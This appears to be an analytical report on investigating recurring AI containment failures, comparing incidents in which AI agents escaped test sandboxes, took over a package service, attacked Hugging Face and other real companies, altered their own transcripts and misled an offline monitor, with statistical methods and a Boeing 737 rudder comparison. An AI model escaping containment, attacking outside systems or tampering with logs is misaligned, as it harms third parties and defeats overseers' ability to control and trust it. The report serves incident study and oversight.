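Chen and colleagues built the time pattern into a tool that looks for similar past incidents. It turns each description into a list of numbers, measures the distance between two lists, and reduces the score as the incidents get further apart in time:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × time apart)

If the time is in days, as seems likely, a gap of 20 days cuts the score to about 0.25% of what it would otherwise be. That may suit an email service, which runs continuously, but it would be a serious mistake for containment failures, which can recur only when someone runs a similar test again. Anthropic's January incident and the one involving its internal research model, probably in June, used the same open path, but the five months between them would reduce the match's score to practically zero.

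### The case against a single root cause

Many accident specialists object to the term "root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several failures at once, none of them sufficient alone. In his view, picking one as the root cause serves a need to assign blame more than it explains the accident. John Allspaw, an engineer who helped popularise blameless postmortems, argued in *The Infinite Hows* (2014) that repeatedly asking "why" produces a single chain of causes, often ending with a person, while asking "how" brings out the conditions in which people were working. Reports from the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, also express scepticism about root cause analysis.

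Even critics who work on outages want some structure. CloudPundit's *Five-P factors for root cause analysis* borrows a model from psychology that separates what made a person vulnerable to a problem, what triggered it and what keeps it going. The last factor is especially relevant to investigating repeated failures, and a search for the origin can easily miss it.

The Hugging Face intrusion gives the critics good evidence. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Software flaws and missed warnings also contributed, and without any one of these, the events of July might have gone differently. But OpenAI also calls the combination "rare and unexpected", which is hard to accept because by the end of May its agents had already met impossible tasks, exchanged messages and reached the internet through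 the same service. An explanation with many causes can become an excuse for not changing anything in particular.

The best reply to the critics is to accept that there are several causes but insist on naming them. To call a failure a recurrence, an investigator must identify at least one condition that was present both times and that someone could have removed. In Anthropic's January incident, the model's target was unreachable, the stop command didn't work, and a path to the internet was open. The research model's incident also involved an unreachable target and an open path, so either could be a root cause of both incidents. Investigators would still need to test whether removing that condition would have prevented them.

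### Whether reviews prevent repeats

Hospitals have long used root cause analysis, with discouraging results. In *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 analyses conducted over eight years at a large American academic hospital system. Several types of event recurred even though staff had analysed them repeatedly. The most common recommendations were training, changes to procedures and reinforcement of existing policy. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more events would have occurred without the reviews. But it shows that completing a review, even several times, is poor evidence that an organisation has dealt with the problem.

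Evidence on connected devices is weaker, but it covers more organisations. Anandayuvaraj and Davis (2022), in *Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development*, searched the *New York Times* and *WIRED* for reports from 2015 to 2021 and found 22 distinct failures at 18 organisations. Fourteen had more than one source, and half were security problems. Some themes were decades old. For example, the US National Research Council was already concerned about poor isolation of safety-critical functions and insecure remote access in 2007, based on failures from the 1990s and 2000s.

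News reports rarely give full technical details, and only one researcher coded the cases, with a second reviewing the process. The themes are also very broad. Anandayuvaraj and Davis find "software evolution" in both the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that failed in the 1980s, and a recent case, although fixing one would not have helped the other. The study supports the claim that industries keep making the same general mistakes. It doesn't show that postmortems fail, especially since Anandayuvaraj and Davis note that many teams never write them.

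A fault in Google's maintenance software once erased the disks of a whole class of machines around the world within minutes. Three years later, a similar incident took a number of these machines out of service. According to Google, the actions from the original postmortem had greatly reduced the extent and speed of the second incident. An investigator should therefore compare the damage from the two incidents as well as check whether the failure came back.

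### What the record must contain

Whether an investigator can compare two failures depends on which records the organisations kept. Public databases are of limited help. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, classes the event as an incident because it harmed Hugging Face's infrastructure. Classifying events by harm makes sense for tracking harm, but two failures with the same cause may do very different amounts of damage.

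*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what a fuller record would need. The most important part is the activity log, which includes the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and everything its tools returned. Developers should keep such logs for both the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers so that investigators can match them. The record should also identify the exact version of the model and the system, and describe the tools, including the access they gave and any errors they produced. In case investigators need more, developers should keep a history of changes to training data, training methods and surrounding software, and be ready to provide the access needed to reconstruct the incident.

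Ezell and colleagues use this information to look for three types of factor. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a term they use for observable behaviour without implying a human-like mind. The framework suits a single agent's failure, but none of the three types covers a manager's decision to restart a test. Investigators can learn about such decisions through interviews. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for the right to interview staff, along with access to transcripts, training data and the models themselves. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users'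 intentions, so investigators have plenty to compare.

Investigators also need records that the agent couldn't alter. OpenAI reports that none of the agents' observed attempts to manipulate their transcripts affected the logs that its graders and monitors received. But METR found transcripts in which agents successfully showed a false command. The two statements may concern different records. Until this is clear, it is safer to check transcripts against network logs and other data from outside the agent's machine.

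A complete record is useful only if someone can find the relevant part. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. The company later widened the search to 481 million and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Five fields for comparing failures

Investigators can compare containment failures in five separate fields. This lets them treat the software, the model and the organisation separately, and say in which respect two failures are the same.

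| Field | Question to answer | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| Way out | What did the model use to get past the limits? | Open path, flaw in a shared service, found credential |
| Missing or failed safeguard | What should have stopped it? | Network isolation, separation between agents, stop command |
| State of the task | Could the model have finished the task as intended? | Solvable, stalled, blocked, never solved, unknown |
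| Model behaviour | What did the model do when it met the obstacle or the opening? | Looked for another route, enlisted other agents, tried to stop |
| Organisational decision | What did people decide, or fail to decide, that let it happen or continue? | No live monitoring, run continued after a warning, early restart |

A task is "blocked" if something it required was missing. "Never solved" is a weaker description, because the task may be possible but extremely hard.

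The next table applies the scheme to OpenAI's failures from May to July and to Anthropic's four incidents. The entries are based on the two companies' accounts, including Anthropic's September assessment.

| Failure | Way out | Missing or failed safeguard | State of the task | Model behaviour | Organisational decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 May | Package service; attempt failed | Service accepted an agent's file | Blocked: documents were online | Looked for another route | None recorded |
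| OpenAI, 12–26 May | Flaw in package service | Separation between agents | Blocked at the start: file missing | Enlisted other agents | Warning did not reach response leaders |
| OpenAI, 26 June – 4 July | Second flaw in package service | Separation between agents; limits on credentials | Unknown; 22% of the test's tasks never solved | Took control of the service and shared access | Run continued after an alert |
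| OpenAI, 8–13 July | New flaw in rebuilt package service | Network controls, which the service bypassed | Mostly never solved | Enlisted other agents; attacked an outside company | Tests restarted with the service in place |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Known flaw in host machine; stolen key | Software updates; protection of keys | At least one task solvable | Entered connected systems; reused earlier agents' material | Service and tests still running |
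| Anthropic, January (Opus 4.6 checkpoint) | Open path | Network isolation; stop command | Blocked: target cut off | Tried to stop, but also looked for another route | No live monitoring |
| Anthropic, probably April (Opus 4.7) | Direct internet connection | Network isolation | Stalled | Treated a real company as part of the exercise | No live monitoring; company name not checked |
| Anthropic, by late July (Mythos 5) | Found credentials | Network isolation | No sign that it was blocked | Explained away evidence that targets were real | No live monitoring |
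| Anthropic, probably June (research model) | Same open path as January | Network isolation | Blocked: target shut down | Looked for another route; eventually stopped | No live monitoring |

Whether these are "the same failure" depends on which column is compared. Anthropic's incidents match in the safeguard column, since all four environments should have been offline, but only two used the same open path. OpenAI's incidents had different flaws, but all of them involved the package service. The companies' organisational decisions also differed. OpenAI received warnings and didn't act on them adequately, whereas Anthropic received none because nobody was watching, so better alerts alone would have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI.

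The failures at the two companies match most clearly in the state of the task. In four of the table's nine rows, the task was blocked, at least at the start, and in a fifth row the agents were mostly discussing tasks that no model had ever solved. The o1 episode of 2024 and some of AISI's runs, which are not in the table, also fit this pattern.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this problem "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The description fits Anthropic's January run almost literally, because the model repeatedly tried to use an exit that didn't work. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, rarely gave up. Both companies therefore have reason to detect broken tasks and give models a reliable way to abandon them, but only OpenAI's evidence suggests that models also need training to use it.

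A containment failure can happen without a blocked task, and a blocked task does not always lead to one. Mythos 5 had already seen a possible way to attack its fictional target when it published malicious software, and OpenAI's timeline for 19 July records that agents solved an intended challenge after taking over parts of the test infrastructure. To judge how much a blocked task raises the risk, we would also need to know how many blocked tasks ended without incident.

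Comparing incidents by separate fields can also correct a company's own comparison. In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw while Claude had used an open path. The ways out did differ, but two of the three incidents Anthropic had found by then began when a model had trouble reaching its target, which is much closer to what happened at OpenAI in May.

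### Matching too loosely and too finely

Investigators can easily match failures on their most striking feature and miss differences in how they happened. Mythos 5 got onto the internet during security tests in both Irregular's environment and AISI's. But Anthropic points out that AISI had granted access on purpose, so closing an accidental opening would have prevented only the failure in Irregular's environment. The two failures may still share a cause in the model's behaviour, but the investigator has to establish that from the transcripts.

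Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from work on vehicle accidents, in which a simple classification groups two crashes because they involve the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries. But the vehicle braked unexpectedly in one crash and misidentified a stop sign in the other. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that incidents with the same type of alert may have different root causes. A shared alert about unusual network traffic, or a shared headline about an escape, is a reason to compare two cases but doesn't show that they are the same failure.

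The opposite mistake is to describe each case in so much detail that nothing ever repeats. Someone who treats each flaw in OpenAI's package service as a separate cause will see a series of first-time failures, and the repair of 5 and 6 July came close to this approach. Describing behaviour too narrowly creates the same problem. Agents stored their messages differently on the July board than in May, but they were doing the same thing. Recording only the new message format would hide a possible link, through training, between the May and July behaviour. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June, while the old board was still in use, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model with access to the service.

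A description of a shared cause has the right level of detail if a single practical change could have removed that cause and prevented both failures. "The flaw of 26 June" is too narrow, because agents got out again after OpenAI had closed it. "Poor security" is too broad, because no single change could remove it. "A shared service that agents can write to and that can reach the internet" is about right, because OpenAI could remove that condition, as it did on 20 July.

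People will still disagree about which failures count as the same. A talk at a 2015 USENIX conference listed the depth of root causes and the alignment of categories among the difficulties of comparing incidents across teams. Two investigators should therefore code the cases separately, using definitions agreed beforehand, and record where they differed. They should also mark a field unknown when the evidence is missing. For example, they should not infer the state of the task on 26 June from what happened in July, even though the agents were taking the same test. OpenAI could fill in that field by checking which tasks the June agents had.

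## Counting cases and allowing for chance

Failures that match in one or more fields may still be unrelated, since a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will get some matches by chance. An investigator also sees only the failures that somebody found. To judge whether a match is more than chance, the investigator needs to know how many cases there were and how many runs could have produced one, and both numbers are hard to get.

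### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic explained in September that this search missed the January incident because, wanting to disclose quickly, it had relied on an AI-driven search that overlooked a whole set of transcripts. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have found the incident, because it was in the set that was overlooked.

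The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. Its first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

That wording does not rule out milder cases. In a separate review of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes without compromising anything outside them. Anyone looking for a repeated cause should count these near misses too, because the same fault can cause serious harm in one run and none in the next.

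Searching the transcripts for internet access works better than searching them for attacks, because the models were assigned to attack something and the usual warning signs appear throughout. When Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers over the models' actions in three of the incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

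Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the second search was thorough. A search that catches 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the result rules out only detection rates below 47%. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the incidents looked like. A fairer test would be to plant transcripts of several kinds of invented failure and count how many the search finds.

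AI reviewers can also be misled by the text they review. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though, because the monitor probably caught the research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. It seems best to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and read whatever either run flags.

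### Incomplete and altered transcripts

METR's figure of roughly 7% for transcripts altered by OpenAI's agents comes from a count of at least 96 out of about 1,300, or 7.4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier used for the count missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board. The figure also covers almost entirely agents that had used the board, so it can't be applied to the tens of thousands of other agents.

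Tampering more ambitious than the small tests METR found would have been harder to detect, but METR expects that it would have found some partly successful attempts if agents had got that far.

Gaps were more common than alterations. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because sandboxes had reset. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Investigators can run the same check whenever they have two records of the same activity, such as transcripts and network logs.

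The way a company selects the transcripts it hands over also matters. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 it gave METR by looking for signs of the intrusion, so the share of agents involved in the attack was bound to be high. It later added 1,196 transcripts, chosen because they mentioned the message board's location, and with those METR could at least ask how many users of the board joined the attack. Neither set was designed to include agents that never found the board, so they can't show why some agents found it and others didn't.

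METR's analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, just as Anthropic used Claude to review Claude. METR noticed no deliberate deception but isn't confident it would have noticed any. If a model and its reviewer miss the same kinds of problems, the count will leave those cases out, and nobody is likely to fix them.

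### Why the disclosures came together

From late July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed failures, which went back as far as January. Much of this bunching is a detection effect, in which known cases rise because people look harder, whether or not failures have become more frequent. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look at far more of them, and its findings led Irregular to check its own logs.

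Several of the disclosures may also describe a single fault. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing company Irregular's own account, says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue that a customer made public on 30 July and "are not materially separate incidents". That issue was the duplicated company name, which led a few customers' models to attack the same real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's unnamed model therefore probably attacked the same site.

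Irregular has an interest in a low count, and its description doesn't cover every incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different exercises, and the name mix-up explains only the Opus 4.7 runs. A fairer count for Irregular's environments would be one name mix-up that affected several customers, plus Anthropic's three other incidents. Google's case may add to that count.

Even the reported details of a single incident can change. Anthropic first reported that its research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but on 10 September it corrected this to say that the model had tried several and got into one.

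Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added more since. A company that runs more tests can expect more failures, even if each run is as safe as before. This doesn't rule out a real increase in the failure rate.

### How many runs could have gone wrong

Exposure is the number of runs in which a failure could have happened, and a count of failures means little without it. Anthropic's July figures show six bad runs in 141,006, or one in 23,501. But four of the six were attempts at the same task by one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which mistook the same real company for the target each time. It is better to count those four as one incident, which leaves three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000.

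With only three incidents, the estimate is very rough. The usual 95% range for the true rate runs from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The January incident can't simply be added, because it came from the set of transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of that set.

The cases in the Hugging Face intrusion were even less independent. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, but they recruited and instructed one another, so they did not make 1,200 separate decisions to break the rules. It is more useful to count how often the behaviour started independently. METR found that agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and that the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Two independent starts on the same day are better evidence of a repeatable tendency than the hundreds of agents who joined later.

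The denominator, 141,006, also has problems. It counts the runs in which Claude could have had internet access, as far as Anthropic could tell. The number of runs that had an open connection would be better, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published it.

In AISI's test, agents had internet access by design, and an agent misused it in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's six bad runs are 0.004% of its total, a rate almost 2,000 times lower. AISI counted milder actions and used different exercises, but a gap that large suggests that many of Anthropic's runs offered little real opportunity for misuse. The rate among runs that did could be far higher than 0.004%. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If most of those simulations had an open connection, agents rarely misused it, but Irregular doesn't say how many had one.

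Long runs also offer more opportunity for containment failures than short ones. According to Irregular, the incidents usually happened hundreds of turns into a simulation. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Developers should still include short runs, since Mythos 5 was on the internet by its 30th action. For each run, they should record whether the connection was open, how long the run lasted and whether the model could have completed the task.

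Comparing models requires knowing how many agents ran on each. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected through the message board, 1,074 came from its internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model may account for more transcripts simply because it had many more agents running, but the number launched on each model is not public.

### Four incidents from one supplier

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in Irregular's tests. How surprising that is depends on the share of tests Irregular supplied, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. The shares in this table are therefore hypothetical, and the last column assumes that all suppliers are the same size.

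| Hypothetical share of tests from Irregular | Chance that all four incidents involve Irregular | Chance that all four involve the same supplier, whichever it is |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6% | 12.5% |
| One quarter | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The middle column is the share raised to the fourth power, which assumes that incidents strike tests at random. A share of one half gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. But nobody had singled out Irregular in advance, and four incidents at any other supplier would have looked just as suspicious. The last column allows for this by letting the first incident happen at any supplier and requiring only the other three to match it.

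The relevant figure is Irregular's share of the exposure, which may be higher than its share of the tests because its simulations were long and complicated, giving models more time to stray. If Irregular accounted for 80% of the exposure, all four incidents would involve it 41% of the time by chance alone.

Investigators may also have searched Irregular's environments more thoroughly than others after learning of the first incidents. This is less of a concern because Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered much more than Irregular's tests and found no comparable incidents elsewhere.

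Physical evidence can show a shared fault more convincingly than any of these percentages. The January run and the research model's run got out by the same open path, so they had a fault in common, whatever Irregular's share of the tests was.

### Unsolved tasks on the message board

Sometimes the exposure is known, and the arithmetic is then much more informative. In the security test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, the 198 never-solved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, by OpenAI's count, and the other 700 made up 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives:

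(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up on the board. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

Chance can't plausibly explain a ratio of that size, but unsolvable tasks may not be the only reason agents misbehaved. Agents work longer on tasks they can't finish, which gives them more time to find the board. Agents with the same task also sometimes formed teams there, so a task that one agent had raised could attract other agents.

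The share of tasks that no model had solved may also differ from the share that are impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, but only 22% had never been solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had found unintended solutions to some impossible tasks. If the estimate is right and agents discussed none of the additional impossible tasks, the ratio for impossible tasks would be between 20 and 31. It would be higher if agents discussed some of them. The association is strong under any of these assumptions.

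A rough estimate from these figures suggests that most agents with a never-solved task didn't join the main board. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a never-solved one. Even if all 1,200 users of the main board came from this group, they would be only 27% of it. Having such a task made an agent much more likely to join, but other factors, including its budget, must also have mattered.

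### How many clean runs are enough

When a developer tests a system after a repair and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the failure could still occur. If a failure has not occurred in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

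If each run fails with probability *p*, all *n* runs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For rare failures, that value is very close to 2.996/*n*, which rounds to 3/*n*.

Anthropic's old rate was three incidents in 141,006 runs. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is 3/*n*, so the company would need about 141,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to the old rate. It could then say only that the new rate was probably no worse than the old one. To show that failures had become at least ten times rarer, it would need 1.4 million clean runs. A short clean record proves very little, because 10,000 runs would come out clean 81% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

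This calculation treats the old rate as exact, although it is estimated from three incidents. Comparing the two periods directly requires a larger *n*. If the rate had never changed, each incident would have had a probability of 141,006/(141,006 + *n*) of falling in the earlier period. The chance that all three did so drops to 5% only when *n* reaches about 242,000.

The clean runs must also be comparable with the old ones in length, type of task and internet access, and they must be independent. A developer could reach 141,000 runs by repeating 200 tasks 705 times each. But if the danger lies in the task, as it did with the duplicated company name, the developer has checked only 200 cases. The upper limit on the share of tasks with such a fault would then be 3/200, or 1.5%.

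For the same reason, it would be wrong to apply the rule to Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. The rule would give an upper limit of one further incident in 160 million, which is meaningless because most of those transcripts probably came from runs with no route to the internet.

Waiting for a clean record is hardly practical when failures are this rare. It is quicker to check directly that the connection is closed, and to study the model in simulations that provoke the behaviour much more often.

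### Coincidences and patterns chosen afterwards

*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, describes a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem related but have no apparent causal connection. The paper offers several explanations. The events may have a hidden cause, or people may notice and remember matches better than non-matches, or count near matches as matches. Very unlikely events can also be expected to happen by chance when there are enough opportunities for them.

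"Methods for Studying Coincidences" describes a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. The press put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance that one particular person with one ticket for each of two particular draws would win both. But millions of people buy tickets repeatedly, and two statisticians calculated that over seven years a double winner somewhere in the United States was more likely than not. Similarly, an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance per run has a 76% chance of happening at least once in 141,006 runs.

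Coincidences are even more common when near matches count. It takes 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday, but only 14 if birthdays a day apart also count. Investigators also count near matches when they treat two slightly different ways of escaping containment as the same.

Comparing incidents in several fields adds more chances for a match. If a field has 20 equally likely entries, there is a 56% chance that at least two of six incidents have the same entry. With five such fields, three incidents are enough for a 54% chance of a match in at least one field. Real entries are not equally likely, which makes accidental matches more frequent. A match in one field out of five is therefore weak evidence by itself, unless the entry is rare, such as a particular path out of a particular environment.

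Some matches have a cause outside the company. OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May and again in July, and OpenAI's timeline shows that another agent had done so on 13 May while looking for a missing protein file. Hugging Face hosts a great many datasets, so agents looking for data are likely to end up there, which could explain three episodes in two months even if nothing else connects them.

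The greatest danger is choosing the pattern after seeing the data. Any handful of incidents will have something in common, and an investigator who looks for it and then calculates the probability that it arose by chance will nearly always get a low figure. Investigators can avoid this by writing down the suspected pattern and then testing it on cases other than the ones that suggested it.

Anthropic's January incident can serve as such a test because the company found it only after publishing the other three. Two of those three began with a model having trouble reaching its target, and the target in the January incident was also unreachable. Anthropic was searching for internet access, not broken targets, so the match is fair confirmation, although it is only one case.

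Anthropic's July explanation, that its models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, did worse. The first new case was the January run. According to Anthropic, none of the model's reasoning passages in that run described the environment as simulated, while 87% treated the targets as part of the exercise, so an explanation that relied specifically on belief in a simulation would have failed to explain it.

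### One cause or separate causes

A shared supplier is some evidence of a common cause, but its strength as a reason to believe in that cause also depends on how plausible the cause was to begin with. *From Mere Coincidences to Meaningful Discoveries* (Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports a new explanation, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the explanation's low initial probability. If the explanation was plausible from the start, the same event may be good evidence for it.

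Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

odds of one cause after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is one cause ÷ chance of the evidence if the causes are separate)

If there are *k* suppliers of equal size and a single faulty one caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, the chance that it was Irregular is 1/*k*. If the causes were separate, the chance that all four incidents happened at Irregular is 1/*k*⁴. The first chance is *k*³ times the second, so the evidence favours one cause by a factor of 8 with two suppliers and 64 with four. The number of suppliers is again hypothetical.

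| Probability of one cause before the evidence | After it, with two suppliers | After it, with four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiments suggest that people are fairly good at judging how strongly a coincidence supports a cause, and go wrong mainly by starting with too high a probability for the cause. Investigators should therefore write down their starting probability and the reasons for it. For a fault in Irregular's environments, 50% seems reasonable, since tests from one supplier are likely to share network settings and staff. Two of the incidents had the same open path, which raises the probability much further.

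The count supports a shared fault in the test environments much more strongly than a shared fault in the models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, while Mythos 5 insisted that the real internet was a simulation. A single cause broad enough to cover both, such as a general tendency to keep going, would also fit almost any other failure, so fitting these four is only weak evidence for it.

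## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

Records and counts can suggest that two failures share a cause. To confirm it, an investigator usually has to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure changes too. Air accident investigators did something like this in the 1990s after events involving three Boeing 737s. They needed the third event and a series of laboratory tests to connect the first two.

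### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled over on its approach to Colorado Springs and hit the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could not determine the cause. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001), a revision of the original report, states that the leading explanations in 1992 were a fault in the controls and a violent rotating wind off the mountains. In September 1994 a second 737, USAir flight 427, went out of control and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board.

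The pilots survived the third event and could describe it. On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 suddenly swung and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. It was flying fast enough for the pilots to counter the roll with the controls on the wings, and all 53 people on board landed unhurt. NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999) says that the captain pressed hard on the left rudder pedal and that it felt stiffer than normal. The rudder is the movable panel on the tail that turns the nose left or right, so his account suggested that it had moved the wrong way.

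Investigators suspected a jam in the valve that directs hydraulic power to the rudder. The valve has two sliding parts, one inside the other. In 1996 the NTSB cooled the control unit from the USAir wreck to about −40°F and fed it hydraulic fluid at 170°F. A new unit worked normally in the same test, but the USAir unit stuck for about five seconds, and stuck again when the investigators repeated it. They found no marks when they took the unit apart, so the lack of marks in a crashed aircraft's valve was no longer evidence against a jam.

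Boeing's engineers found from the test data how a jam could reverse the rudder. If the outer slide stuck far enough from its central position, a hard push on the pedal could drive the inner slide too far and move the rudder the opposite way. The NTSB then used a tool to jam three units and measure how far off center the outer slide had to stick. In one direction, the rudder stalled or reversed when the slide stuck at 38% of its travel in a new unit, but at only 17% in the Eastwind unit and 12% in the USAir unit. In the other direction, the figures were 54%, 30% and 41%, respectively. The United unit was too badly damaged to test.

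The NTSB had already checked the valve from United flight 585 for a different kind of rudder reversal, which a ground check on another aircraft had revealed in July 1992. Examiners correctly found that the valve could not have failed that way, but this ruled out only one mechanism.

Even with the later tests, nobody established what could have caused a jam in ordinary flight. The temperature difference between the valve and the fluid entering it reached 180°F in the test that jammed the USAir unit, but stayed within about 13°F in test flights. Simulations didn't show whether NTSB's or Boeing's account of the Eastwind flight was right, because both matched the recorded heading to within 1°. Boeing's account required a light press on the right pedal almost instantly after the first disturbance. NTSB rejected it because both pilots remembered the captain pressing the left pedal hard. In a later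 test flight, the captain also took three fifths of a second to react, even though he knew what was coming.

The NTSB concluded that the same kind of rudder reversal had most likely caused all three events, and in 2001 it changed its finding on the 1991 crash to match. AVweb's *USAir 427* reproduces Boeing's objection that a theoretical explanation needs conclusive evidence before it can become the probable cause. That objection is reasonable for each crash taken alone, but the 737 had flown 92 million hours by the NTSB's count, and a fault that rare may never leave conclusive evidence. The NTSB kept to "most likely" in its findings and warned that the redesigned rudder system could still fail in other ways.

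### What can be rerun with a model

Unlike the NTSB, investigators of AI failures can put the same model back into the same situation hundreds of times. A model's output varies by chance, so the original transcript shows only one of many ways the run could have gone. Rerunning it from a chosen point shows how typical the original run was. This requires the exact version of the model and a complete transcript.

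| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling: restart the model partway through a transcript, with some of the evidence edited | Whether that evidence changes what the model does next | How the model would have acted from the start, because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehaviour |
| Follow-up questions: pause the transcript and question the model | What the model will acknowledge, and whether its answers are consistent | What it believed at the time; answers vary with the wording |
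| Replay: let a different model continue the transcript | Whether that model would carry on | Whether it would have got into that position itself |
| Rebuilding: run a simulated version of the scenario from the beginning | How often each model misbehaves unaided | The rate in real use, since the model may correctly suspect a simulation |
| Training records: search past training for the behaviour | Whether it occurred, earned rewards and became more common | Whether those rewards caused the later failure |

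The rates from such experiments depend heavily on the set-up. In its longer reruns, Anthropic had a Claude model make up the tool responses and had AI graders classify the results. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the other.

### Changing one piece of evidence

When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name resembled its target's, it might have missed why it mattered that the company was real, or assumed it had permission. Anthropic tested these explanations separately by adding different evidence to the transcript and rerunning parts of it.

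| Evidence added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's systems | Reruns in which it tried to change data, get around a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

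Permission clearly mattered more than signs of reality. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition, which would make the drop from 69% to 67% a difference of one rerun. With so few reruns, the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about 20 percentage points, so it shows only that signs of reality had no large effect. The fall to 23% is much too big to be due to chance. By the rule of three, the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

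The model's written reasoning considered whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns of the key moments. When Anthropic asked directly, the model claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. This follow-up question was somewhat leading, but the answers and the reruns together suggest that the model had assumed it had permission and never checked.

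Evidence changed Claude Mythos 5's behavior much less. Anthropic reran the model from two points, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to settle on publishing malicious software. At the later point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, the share of reruns in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed between 74% and 89%.

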